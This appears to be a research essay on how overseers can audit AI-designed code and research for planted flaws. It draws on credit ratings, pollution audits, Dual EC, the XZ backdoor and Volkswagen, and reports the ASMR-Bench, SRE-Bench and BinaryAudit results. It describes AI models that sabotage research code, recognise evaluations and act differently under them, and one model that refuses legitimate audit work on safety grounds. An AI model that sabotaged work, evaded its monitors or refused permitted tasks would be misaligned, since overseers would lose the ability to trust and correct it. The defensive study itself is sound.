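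This is probably because each company that issues bonds provides only a small share of an agency's income, and investors could judge bond ratings against a long record. A few large banks brought most of the mortgage deals, and CDOs built from subprime mortgages had hardly any record. Moody's income from structured products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Concern for reputation constrains auditors least when products are new and customers are few, as in the market for evaluating advanced AI systems.

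Competition can further weaken rating agencies' incentive to be accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch had gained more or less of the market for company ratings. Where Fitch had gained more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Adding an auditor paid by someone else had a better effect. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating them too. The companies still paid S&P, but Egan-Jones's ratings made it easier to notice when S&P was lenient.

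### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of these studies compare deals or companies that may have differed in other ways. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial covering 473 factories over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and, as with credit ratings, they chose the auditor and paid the fee.

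The researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories:

- the regulator assigned the auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards
- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the report matched these repeat measurements

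Under the old rules, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

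Some auditing firms worked at factories in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They knew how to measure smoke but had a reason not to report what they measured at the other factories, so ignorance or bad equipment can't explain the false reports.

The trial changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It also depended on a flaw that anyone with the right instrument could measure, and on a regulator that could punish a factory for a bad reading. Better incentives lead auditors to report the flaws they can find. If a flaw is hidden too well for them to find, the same reform might only make their reports of finding nothing more honest.

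### A training reward instead of a fee

An AI auditor has no fee to lose, but a badly chosen training reward can unintentionally make it lenient. Suppose the auditor from the first section, which catches 80% of tampered artifacts and flags 10% of honest ones, is trained on examples of which 1% are tampered with, and developers penalise every wrong verdict equally. If the auditor acts on its suspicions, it is wrong about 10.1% of the time (0.2% missed flaws and 9.9% false alarms). If it passes everything, it is wrong only 1% of the time, so training will push it towards approving every artifact. Acting on its suspicions earns a better score only if the penalty for a missed flaw is more than 12 times the penalty for a false alarm.

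A rating agency makes the same comparison when it weighs its fee against the damage from a visible failure. Developers can correct the balance by raising the penalty for missed flaws or by including more tampered examples. But someone at the company has to choose that balance, and a stricter auditor delays more releases. If staff mark the auditor's flags as mistakes whenever they can't confirm them, the auditor will learn to report only the flaws that staff can easily confirm.

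The company can also shop for an auditor, for example by trying ten auditing models, or ten sets of instructions for one model, and keeping whichever raises the fewest objections. With errors like those in the ratings example, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten will be too generous, even if none of them is biased. The company can end up with a lenient auditor without wanting one, because an engineer who is trying to reduce false alarms and has no reliable count of missed flaws would make the same choice.

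An AI auditor from the same developer as the designer may share its weights, and therefore its blind spots or hidden aim. Like any auditor, it also judges only the evidence it receives. The banks chose the loans that Clayton reviewed, and an AI designer that writes the project's log or selects which experiments to report has similar control. Changing the auditor's rewards would not remove that control, because the designer would still assemble the evidence.

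### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Outside evaluators are less exposed to a developer's training choices, but they need access to the developer's systems and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has tried to keep money out of its relationship with developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment of the company, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it isn't short of funds.

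That assessment, published on 5 November 2026, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and did not look for planted flaws. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny reports that 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

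An outside reader can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

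Anthropic's reason for the redaction is plausible. A detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help competitors, and METR worries about faster progress at other companies. But outsiders can't tell a redaction made for this reason from one made to hide something embarrassing. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused in a letter of 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the text from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems right about competitors, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

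Access did give METR information that the public lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report, and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

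METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic earlier, in May, writing that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have been gentler, so this is decent evidence that METR is independent in practice. Anthropic gave it more access afterwards.

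It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because the company decides which outsiders get access and on what terms. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company with a veto can suppress unfavorable reviews, as a bank does with unwelcome ratings, and outsiders who see only the published reviews can't tell how many it has blocked.

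Anthropic has since changed its terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its results. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a partial version of the disclosure rule that Bolton and colleagues recommend, because readers learn that something was redacted but not what it was.

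Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Without that evidence, an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator can issue the same one-page verdict as a good one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, also doubts that auditing is yet the right model, because AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. In Gujarat, by contrast, legal limits defined what counted as a violation.

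### Which remedies work for AI auditors

Random assignment works for AI auditors if it takes the choice of auditor away from the company and the designer. A designer that can't predict which model will examine its work can't tune a flaw to that model's weaknesses. But the auditors in the pool must differ from one another, so choosing at random among ten copies of one model doesn't help. Very few outside organisations can yet assess a leading AI company.

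In a related experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and picked the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves, which suggests that the inspectors knew where to look. An overseer of AI systems might therefore assign auditors at random but let them decide which parts of an artifact to examine most closely.

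Human evaluators of AI can easily be paid independently, and METR more or less is already. But METR needed Anthropic's agreement, whereas the factories couldn't keep their auditors out. Access is the larger part of the problem, and a central fund for AI evaluators wouldn't solve it unless a regulator could also guarantee access. For an AI auditor, the equivalent of independent pay is independent training, in which someone other than the developer of the AI designer would choose the auditor's examples and penalties and judge it by the flaws it misses as well as by its false alarms.

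Re-checks are the most promising of the Gujarat reforms for AI auditors, but they need a trustworthy second measurement. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution reading. If nobody can tell whether an AI-designed artifact contains a flaw, a second audit only adds another opinion. Overseers can get around this by slipping artifacts with known flaws into the auditor's ordinary work. With 100 such artifacts, they can estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within about ten percentage points. They can easily run many of these tests, since an AI auditor can examine thousands of artifacts and doesn't remember earlier ones unless somebody gives it a record. The method works only if the auditor can't distinguish the test cases from the real ones, and it covers only flaws that people can think of.

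Re-checks also affect people and AI systems differently. The Gujarat auditors became more truthful because they expected their measurements to be repeated and knew that a false report could cost them money. A trained model doesn't necessarily behave differently when told that its work will be re-checked. Re-checks reliably change behaviour only if developers use the results to retrain or replace the model. Reputation is also a weaker check on a model that its developer will soon replace.

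Overseers can restore an AI auditor to its state before an audit, change one detail and run the audit again, which nobody can do with a human auditor. If the verdict becomes more lenient when the file names the auditor's own developer as the designer, that is direct evidence of bias, even if overseers don't know whether the artifact was safe.

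## How deliberate flaws in software, cryptography and cars came to light

Money explains much of what rating agencies and pollution auditors missed. It explains less about why checkers missed the flaws planted in a cryptographic standard, a piece of Linux software and more than half a million American cars, because most of those checkers had no reason to be lenient.

### A constant of unknown origin

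Encryption depends on secret numbers that outsiders can't predict. Computers usually get them from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a longer sequence of numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, supplied one such generator, Dual EC, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made it a standard in June 2006. The standard includes fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret key that would let them predict the generator's output after seeing a short stretch of it.

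Warnings began before the standard was final, according to a history by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), *Dual EC*. In October 2004 one of NIST's editors asked where a constant had come from. A colleague replied that there was a more open way to generate it, but that the NSA had ruled this out and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. By January 2005 two Certicom employees had worked out how the backdoor could operate, and a Microsoft researcher reported it to a parallel standards committee that year. In 2006 academics showed that the output wasn't properly random. Two Microsoft researchers described the possible backdoor at a conference in August 2007. NIST replied to critics that it had no evidence that anyone held the key, and kept the standard.

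Cryptographers then assumed that Dual EC was dead, partly because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos that appear to confirm the agency engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC. One of them, from RSA Security, used it by default, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC six years after the public warning.

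NIST was a weaker auditor in this report's sense. In an internal draft, the editor, Kelsey, marked a passage on the underlying mathematics as "the limit of my competence" and asked the NSA and others for help. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), Kelsey acknowledged that people had identified both the bias and the possible backdoor while NIST was still writing the standard, and that NIST had failed to fix them adequately. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded in an outside review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), that NIST may take the NSA's advice but must be able to assess and reject it.

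Skilled outsiders found the problem using only the published text, but they could show only that the designer had been able to keep a key. NIST did nothing because there was no proof that the designer had kept one. It would have been safer to reject any design that gave its maker that opportunity. NIST's standards already included a way to choose the constants that lets the chooser prove they hold no key, but Kelsey says nobody seems to have ever used it. NIST also refused to certify products that replaced the NSA's constants with their own.

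Public reviewers also missed that NIST had added a step to the algorithm in March 2007. The official reason was different, but the step made the backdoor work in cases where ordinary use would have disrupted it. Although some experts had noticed the step and understood why it mattered, Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* records that nobody recognised it as a later addition until January 2014. Anyone could have discovered this earlier by comparing the two public versions of the standard.

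### Half a second too slow

XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, one of its maintainers released versions with a backdoor that could let an outsider into computers through SSH, the usual program for remote login. The maintainer had contributed to the project for about two years, probably under a false name. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two tampered releases to late February and 9 March. The project's other maintainer and the organisations that package software for Linux were the main parties able to check the releases.

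Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-error checker was also reporting problems in the compression software, xz. Freund (2024) announced the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, about five weeks after the first of two tampered releases. Few Linux systems had adopted either release by then, and most of those were pre-release versions.

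Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher, and he published before he had worked out exactly what the backdoor allowed. He was probably less skilled at this kind of work than whoever wrote it. He still found it because he knew how long a login should take and kept investigating the discrepancy.

Freund could easily have been misled. The memory errors had already appeared elsewhere, and whoever planted the backdoor had discussed "fixes" for them on mailing lists and released a second version that tried to hide them. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some tools for examining running programs, so at first Freund couldn't reproduce the slowdown outside the system's normal startup. He might not have looked at all if the backdoor had run a little faster.

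Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where volunteers would normally read the source. A second build made from the repository would therefore have differed from the release. But rebuilding from the packaged release would have reproduced the backdoor, so the second build must start from the files that the reviewers read.

### When the source code looks clean

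Reading a program's complete source code may not reveal a hidden flaw. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that the computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out that a tampered compiler can add a flaw to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. An auditor could then read every line of source for both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

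Ken Thompson had tried this on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. By his later account, someone there noticed something odd in the compiled file and began to investigate. In the process, they happened to build the compiler slightly differently, which broke the mechanism. Some months later the flaw was gone, though they had removed it without understanding it.

David A. Wheeler published a systematic defence in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler from an independent source:

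1. The auditor uses the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect one.
2. The auditor uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The auditor compares the final file, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The first step alone isn't enough, because two honest compilers translate the same source into different files. But the compiler produced in the first step should behave as its source code directs, so in the second step it should produce exactly the file that an honest copy of the suspect compiler would. If the files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. When Wheeler applied the method, GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, passed, and a compiler containing a deliberate flaw failed.

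This result is encouraging for weaker auditors because the second compiler can be slow, simple and much worse than the suspect one. It may also have flaws, as long as they don't affect this test. However, compilation must give the same output every time, or an untampered compiler will fail too. An overseer could try the same approach on a trained model by repeating its training on independent machines. That would take as much computation as the original training, and tiny differences in how machines round numbers can make two untampered runs end with different weights.

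Diverse double-compiling also leaves the auditor to judge the source code. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, try to hide a flaw from people reading the source code. In 2015 they had to write a program that compared radiation measurements for nuclear disarmament inspections but could report a false match. Judges favour short programs and flaws that would pass for honest mistakes if found.

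Even when experienced programmers know that a winning entry contains a trick, they often can't find it until they read the explanation. This shows that readers can miss a deliberate flaw in a short program. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody counts the readers who find the flaw and the contest publishes the cleverest entries. Reviewers at work are in some ways worse off, because they have far more code to read and usually no particular reason to suspect it.

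### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen programmed the software in its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn the full emissions controls on only during them. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that in ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cheating involved about 590,000 cars in the United States, and up to 11 million worldwide according to The Irish Times' *Unsealed papers in VW scandal reveal panic among engineers*. It began with model year 2009 cars and came to light in 2015.

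The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) were supposed to check the cars. The EPA had dealt with such "defeat devices" since 1973, including Volkswagen's in 1974, but it relied on standard tests whose speeds, accelerations and duration were public. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives two further reasons for the failure. Diesel cars were too small a part of the market to get much attention, and Volkswagen hadn't declared the software, although the rules required it to. Outside experts also told the inspectors that people had expected the risk of large penalties and a ruined reputation to deter any manufacturer. Volkswagen eventually paid $4.3 billion in US penalties.

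Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions by putting measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half and a third of the limit, respectively. The third car met the standard on the road except on hilly routes, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

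The contract for the study was worth about $69,000. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, says serendipity played a major role. The team was looking for cars with particular kinds of exhaust treatment, not cars it suspected.

The measurements didn't show that anyone had cheated. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, even an illegal defeat device can result from poor design. ICCT (2015), the research organisation that commissioned the road study, distinguishes Volkswagen's device from the legal loopholes that other manufacturers used to pass tests with cars that polluted more on the road. Volkswagen's admission came 16 months after the road measurements, and its employees spent that time looking for excuses. "We need a story for the situation!" one of them wrote in May 2015.

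A Volkswagen manager helped to end the cheating by telling an official at the California Air Resources Board (CARB) about the software in August 2015, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017). The Justice Department says another manager met CARB that month to get more diesel cars approved, without revealing the software. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September, after CARB and the EPA had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The conspiracy had lasted nearly ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*.

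The EPA now also uses road measurements and unannounced variations on its standard tests, and has caught at least one other manufacturer this way. The variations can be small. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a car driven through an altered version of the official European test, with speeds always within 14 km/h of the original. Its nitrogen oxide emissions rose from about 180 to 584 milligrams per kilometre. A second altered version changed them by only 24 milligrams per kilometre, so a tester may have to try several variations.

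### Defeat devices in AI systems

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea of an emissions defeat device to AI models that behave differently under evaluation. It defines a model as having a defeat device if some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the model's behaviour changes with that feature in an undeclared way, and the change makes the model do better on the test's stated criterion during testing than in use. The definition therefore excludes a model that openly refuses a suspicious request. It doesn't require intent, so it covers behaviour that emerged in training as well as behaviour that somebody installed.

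In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. This is one of Ferrara's examples, and it required no deception by the model itself.

Ferrara's proposed test holds the task fixed and varies one kind of cue at a time: the form of the prompt, technical data such as the system prompt, who seems to be asking, how much the input resembles known test material, and signs of monitoring. If the model's behaviour changes sharply with one kind of cue and hardly at all with the others, the model is probably responding to that cue. Auditors could run the test with black-box access. Ferrara hasn't tried it, and acknowledges that it would miss a model that relies on some other cue.

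The comparison between cars and AI holds best for the auditor's mistake, which was to use a predictable test. The EPA certified cars with a fixed, published test, so carmakers could prepare for it. AI developers who reuse well-known evaluations give a model or its maker the same chance. Varying the test should help in both cases. The comparison is a weaker guide to what happens next, for three reasons.

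Volkswagen's cars had to pollute in ordinary driving, because that was where the company gained from weaker emissions controls, so almost any long drive with the right equipment would have exposed them. But an overseer could watch a model with a backdoor in real use for years and see nothing wrong. The cars are therefore much more like a model that is routinely worse in use than in tests than like one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

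A car's software also could not detect the measuring equipment in the boot, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested, even when the test is new. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.83. Emissions law also sets a limit in grams, so a large excess is hard to dispute, whereas an auditor who sees a model's research advice change may not know which version is worse.

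Ferrara also raises a problem like Ken Thompson's. When developers use one AI model to judge another during training, a flaw in the judge can pass into the model it trains, and that model's test results may not reveal it. A second judge from a different developer might help, but even judges without hidden flaws will often disagree, so a mismatch between them would be much weaker evidence than a mismatch between compilers.

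### The flaws that nobody found

Four things exposed these flaws, and each would have failed against a different kind of designer:

| What exposed the flaw | What it depends on | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring behaviour outside the test | The flaw is active in ordinary use | A flaw that waits for a secret trigger |
| An independent second build | Trustworthy source code and a second tool without the same flaw | A flaw in the source code itself |
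| A stray side effect | The designer makes a slip and somebody is curious about it | A flaw with no noticeable cost |
| An insider or a leak | Somebody who knows is willing to talk | A designer who works alone |

The last row might have no equivalent for an AI designer, because an AI can do a whole team's work without telling any person what it has planted. Its written reasoning and logs might partly substitute, if it doesn't control what goes into them.

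These cases can't show how often such methods fail, because every known case is a flaw that somebody found. Suppose designers plant 100 flaws, of which 20 have a noticeable side effect and 80 have none. If auditors find half of the first kind and 1% of the second, they will find about 11 flaws, 10 of them with a side effect. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that side effects nearly always expose planted flaws, although about 89 of the 100 would still be hidden.

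The same bias affects how long flaws seem to last. The XZ backdoor survived for five weeks and Volkswagen's software for years, but flaws that nobody has found are missing from the list. The bias also affects Ferrara's collection of 30 cases, of which 19 emerged in training and 11 were engineered. Ferrara gathered them from published research and showed at most two for each combination of cue and behaviour, so the counts are weak evidence of which kind is more common.

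The known cases show that people with modest resources have caught flaws planted by a spy agency, a large carmaker and a patient impostor. Measuring a catch rate requires someone to plant flaws and keep a list of them.

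## Experiments with flaws planted in code and research projects

Auditing Sabotage Bench, or ASMR-Bench, released in April 2026, measures how often auditors catch flaws planted in AI research. It covers nine existing machine-learning projects. Each has an honest version that reproduces the project's main finding and one or two sabotaged versions that give a different finding.

One of the projects studies subliminal learning, in which an AI model instructed to like owls passes this preference to a second model through training data that contains only numbers. The honest code reproduces the effect, but a sabotaged version changes the training data so that the effect disappears. A developer who trusted the sabotaged version would conclude that models can't pass on traits this way and might not guard against it.

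Each auditor received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. The auditor gave a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes. The AI auditors were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the fullest access, they could read all the code and run experiments. The human auditors had 15 minutes for the paper and an hour and 45 minutes for the code. They could use AI models and also received an audit by GPT-5.2.

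| | AUROC | Right fix listed first | Right fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Best AI result on flaws made by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

Gemini did clearly better than guessing, but in about a quarter of comparisons it rated an honest project as more suspicious than a sabotaged one. When the right fix wasn't first on its list, it was among the other four only about a fifth of the time. So Gemini probably had more trouble recognising the flaw at all than choosing between several good suspects.

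The gap between Gemini and the human auditors is too small to mean much, because four percentage points is less than one flaw when there are at most 18 sabotaged versions. The human auditors also started from an AI audit and said they relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so they weren't an independent check on the models. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors with AI help reached only 0.59, though the uncertainty range included 0.68.

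### Formal errors, design choices and omissions

ASMR-Bench distinguishes formal errors in code or mathematics from bad design choices, such as unsuitable prompts, data or training settings. Gemini listed the right fix for nearly every formal error. For four of the design flaws, every auditor, human or AI, listed the right fix less than 20% of the time.

A formal error contradicts something the auditor can see. Suppose a researcher tests a model for a dangerous behaviour with 500 prompts and sees it ten times, but the code divides by 5,000 and reports a rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. An auditor can spot this without knowing how common the behaviour really is.

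Now suppose the arithmetic is right but the researcher used only 20 prompts. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of responses, there is a 67% chance that it never appears, in which case the researcher will report that the model seems safe. But 20 prompts would be plenty for a behaviour that occurs half the time, and a small test may be reasonable if each prompt is expensive. Whether using 20 prompts is a flaw therefore depends on how often the behaviour occurs, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. The auditor has to predict what a larger test would show or run one, and a two-hour audit leaves little time to run one.

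The makers think the hardest design flaws to find are omissions, where the paper doesn't mention a choice that is crucial to the result. The auditor has to know from experience what is missing, because checking what the paper does say won't reveal it. This fits Wentworth's view that people do worst on properties they never thought to check, although the makers' ranking rests partly on their impressions. A standard list of choices that every paper must report would presumably help, but only with choices that somebody had thought to include.

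Design flaws are also harder to punish, because it is hard to prove that a researcher used 20 prompts in order to deceive, whereas a formal error that reverses the result looks bad once somebody finds it. A few of the sabotaged choices in the benchmark were reasonable but happened to produce the wrong result.

### Innocent oddities

Honest researchers leave bugs, strange patterns and debatable choices in their code. In ASMR-Bench, these made auditors more suspicious of honest projects and took up places on the list of five fixes. One of the benchmark's creators later said that finding something suspicious was often easier than deciding whether it was deliberate.

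Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were mostly too suspicious and gave most projects a probability of sabotage above 50%. Gemini often went above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to stay closer to the middle. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tended to accept oddities as reasonable and gave most projects less than 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. A team that read only Opus's probabilities could therefore have approved a sabotaged project even though Opus's report contained the fix.

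AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an auditor is more suspicious of every project by the same amount. But pooling the scores of auditors with different standards can lower it. Suppose one auditor gives a sabotaged project 90 and an honest one 70, while a more trusting auditor gives 40 and 20. Each ranks their own pair correctly and has an AUROC of 1.0. In the pooled scores, the sabotaged project with 40 ranks below the honest one with 70. Only three of the four pairings of a sabotaged project with an honest one are in the right order, so the AUROC drops to 0.75.

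The human auditors' standards varied more from person to person than a single model's did from one audit to the next. The figure of 0.68 therefore probably understates how well each person could tell flawed projects from sound ones. Overseers could avoid this by having each auditor judge several projects and comparing only scores from the same auditor.

A team that wants a correct result may not need to know whether a flaw was deliberate. It could make all five suggested changes and rerun the experiment. With Gemini's lists, this would repair about half the sabotaged projects. But rerunning takes computing time, and some of the changes might worsen an experiment that wasn't sabotaged. This approach also wouldn't identify a hostile designer, who could then try again.

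### When an AI makes the flaw

The makers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the honest code and asked them to sabotage it. Claude was the better saboteur. Its flaws were about as hard for AI auditors to detect as the human-made ones but much easier to locate (last row of the table). The best auditor's five suggestions still missed 27% of Claude's flaws. Designer and auditor were about equally capable, so matching the designer's ability doesn't seem to be enough, at least for research code.

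The human and AI saboteurs had a large advantage because they could run the experiment with a flaw and try another if the finding hadn't changed. Most of the human-made flaws didn't change the finding on the first attempt, since machine-learning experiments often give the same overall result after one setting changes. An AI system whose overseers log every run couldn't use this trial and error unnoticed. It would have to predict what the honest experiment would show and which choice would reverse it. The benchmark therefore probably overstates what a closely watched AI system could have done in April 2026. AI systems will presumably get better at such predictions as they do more research.

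The benchmark may also have helped the auditors by drawing all nine projects from existing papers. A model that remembered a published finding had a reason to suspect a codebase that contradicted it, a clue it would not have with new research. Nine projects is also a small sample, and the benchmark's makers warn that developers could easily tune an auditor to it. The results predate the models of autumn 2026.

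### Reading compiled programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports newer results on a related task, working out what a program does from the compiled file alone. Its benchmark, SRE-Bench, uses 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing them from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. The researchers compiled the programs in various ways to produce 262 files, each with six tasks.

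Two of its five types of program are especially relevant to planted flaws. In four games, the experts hid six behaviours that never occur in normal play. Four other programs are harmless imitations of malware, and the model has to write a tool that undoes their effects without damaging the user's own data.

| Model, with public safeguards | All six tasks solved | Average number of hidden game behaviours triggered | Average number of malware effects removed |
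|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% of 181 files | no gradable results | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% of 254 files | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27% of 223 files | 2.7 | 0.2 |

GPT-6 Astra left 81 of the 262 files without a gradable result, mainly because it refused the work on safety grounds. Counting these as failures lowers its score from 82% to 57%. Developers who want AI auditors will have to give them different safeguards from those in public products, so that they don't refuse to examine suspicious software.

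Spence and colleagues also ran some models without safeguards or a spending limit, four times on each file. GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks in at least one of its four attempts on 260 of the 262 files. Since 64 of the files are games, it must have triggered every hidden behaviour in at least 62 games.

This is good evidence that an auditor who reads the program can find a flaw that ordinary testing would miss. A player would almost never meet the conditions that trigger these behaviours. But the model's task was to find hidden behaviours, so it knew that there were some. Every game contained them, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms. The triggers also had to be recoverable from the program. If a digital signature protected the backdoor, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, the model could find the signature check but not trigger the backdoor.

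The researchers could tell which attempts had succeeded because they had a grading program with the right answers. On 69 files, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and an auditor without the grading program would have to work out which attempt to trust. Spence and colleagues didn't test any method for doing this.

Audits were much harder when the program was both large and new. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both fully solved a new file compressor of 1,100 lines, and a well-known one with about 200 changed lines, in about ten minutes or less and for under $3 per file. On a new compressor of realistic size, they needed about an hour and a half and $24 to $31, and GPT-5.5 fully solved only three of eight versions. Auditors may not recognise most of an artifact that an AI system has designed from scratch. The full-sized programs in SRE-Bench are also only about a sixtieth as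 long as the code that Claude added to Bun.

Companies often wrap their software in layers that make it hard to analyse. When the researchers wrapped the software in this way, Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.3 tasks to 0.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.7 to 2.5, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.1. An overseer with a weaker auditor would do better to refuse wrapped software, as with obfuscated networks.

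### Backdoors in ordinary server software

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested detection more directly, though on a small scale and with older models. The researchers, who work with the software firm Quesma, built a benchmark called BinaryAudit by adding backdoors to open-source server programs. They gave AI models only the compiled files. In most tasks, a model had to determine whether the file contained a backdoor and which function it was in.

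Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 49% of the backdoors. Across all models, 28% of audits of clean files produced a false alarm. The backdoors weren't sophisticated, and Grabowski and colleagues think a skilled human analyst could have found them fairly easily. In a few tasks, they showed a model three files and asked only which ones had backdoors. They expected this to be easier, but it wasn't.

One backdoor ran any command that an attacker sent to the server. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran commands, but decided this was a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake in another audit and described in detail a backdoor that wasn't there. These are single cases, but they resemble the results in ASMR-Bench, where Opus tended to explain oddities away and a slightly newer Gemini flagged almost everything.

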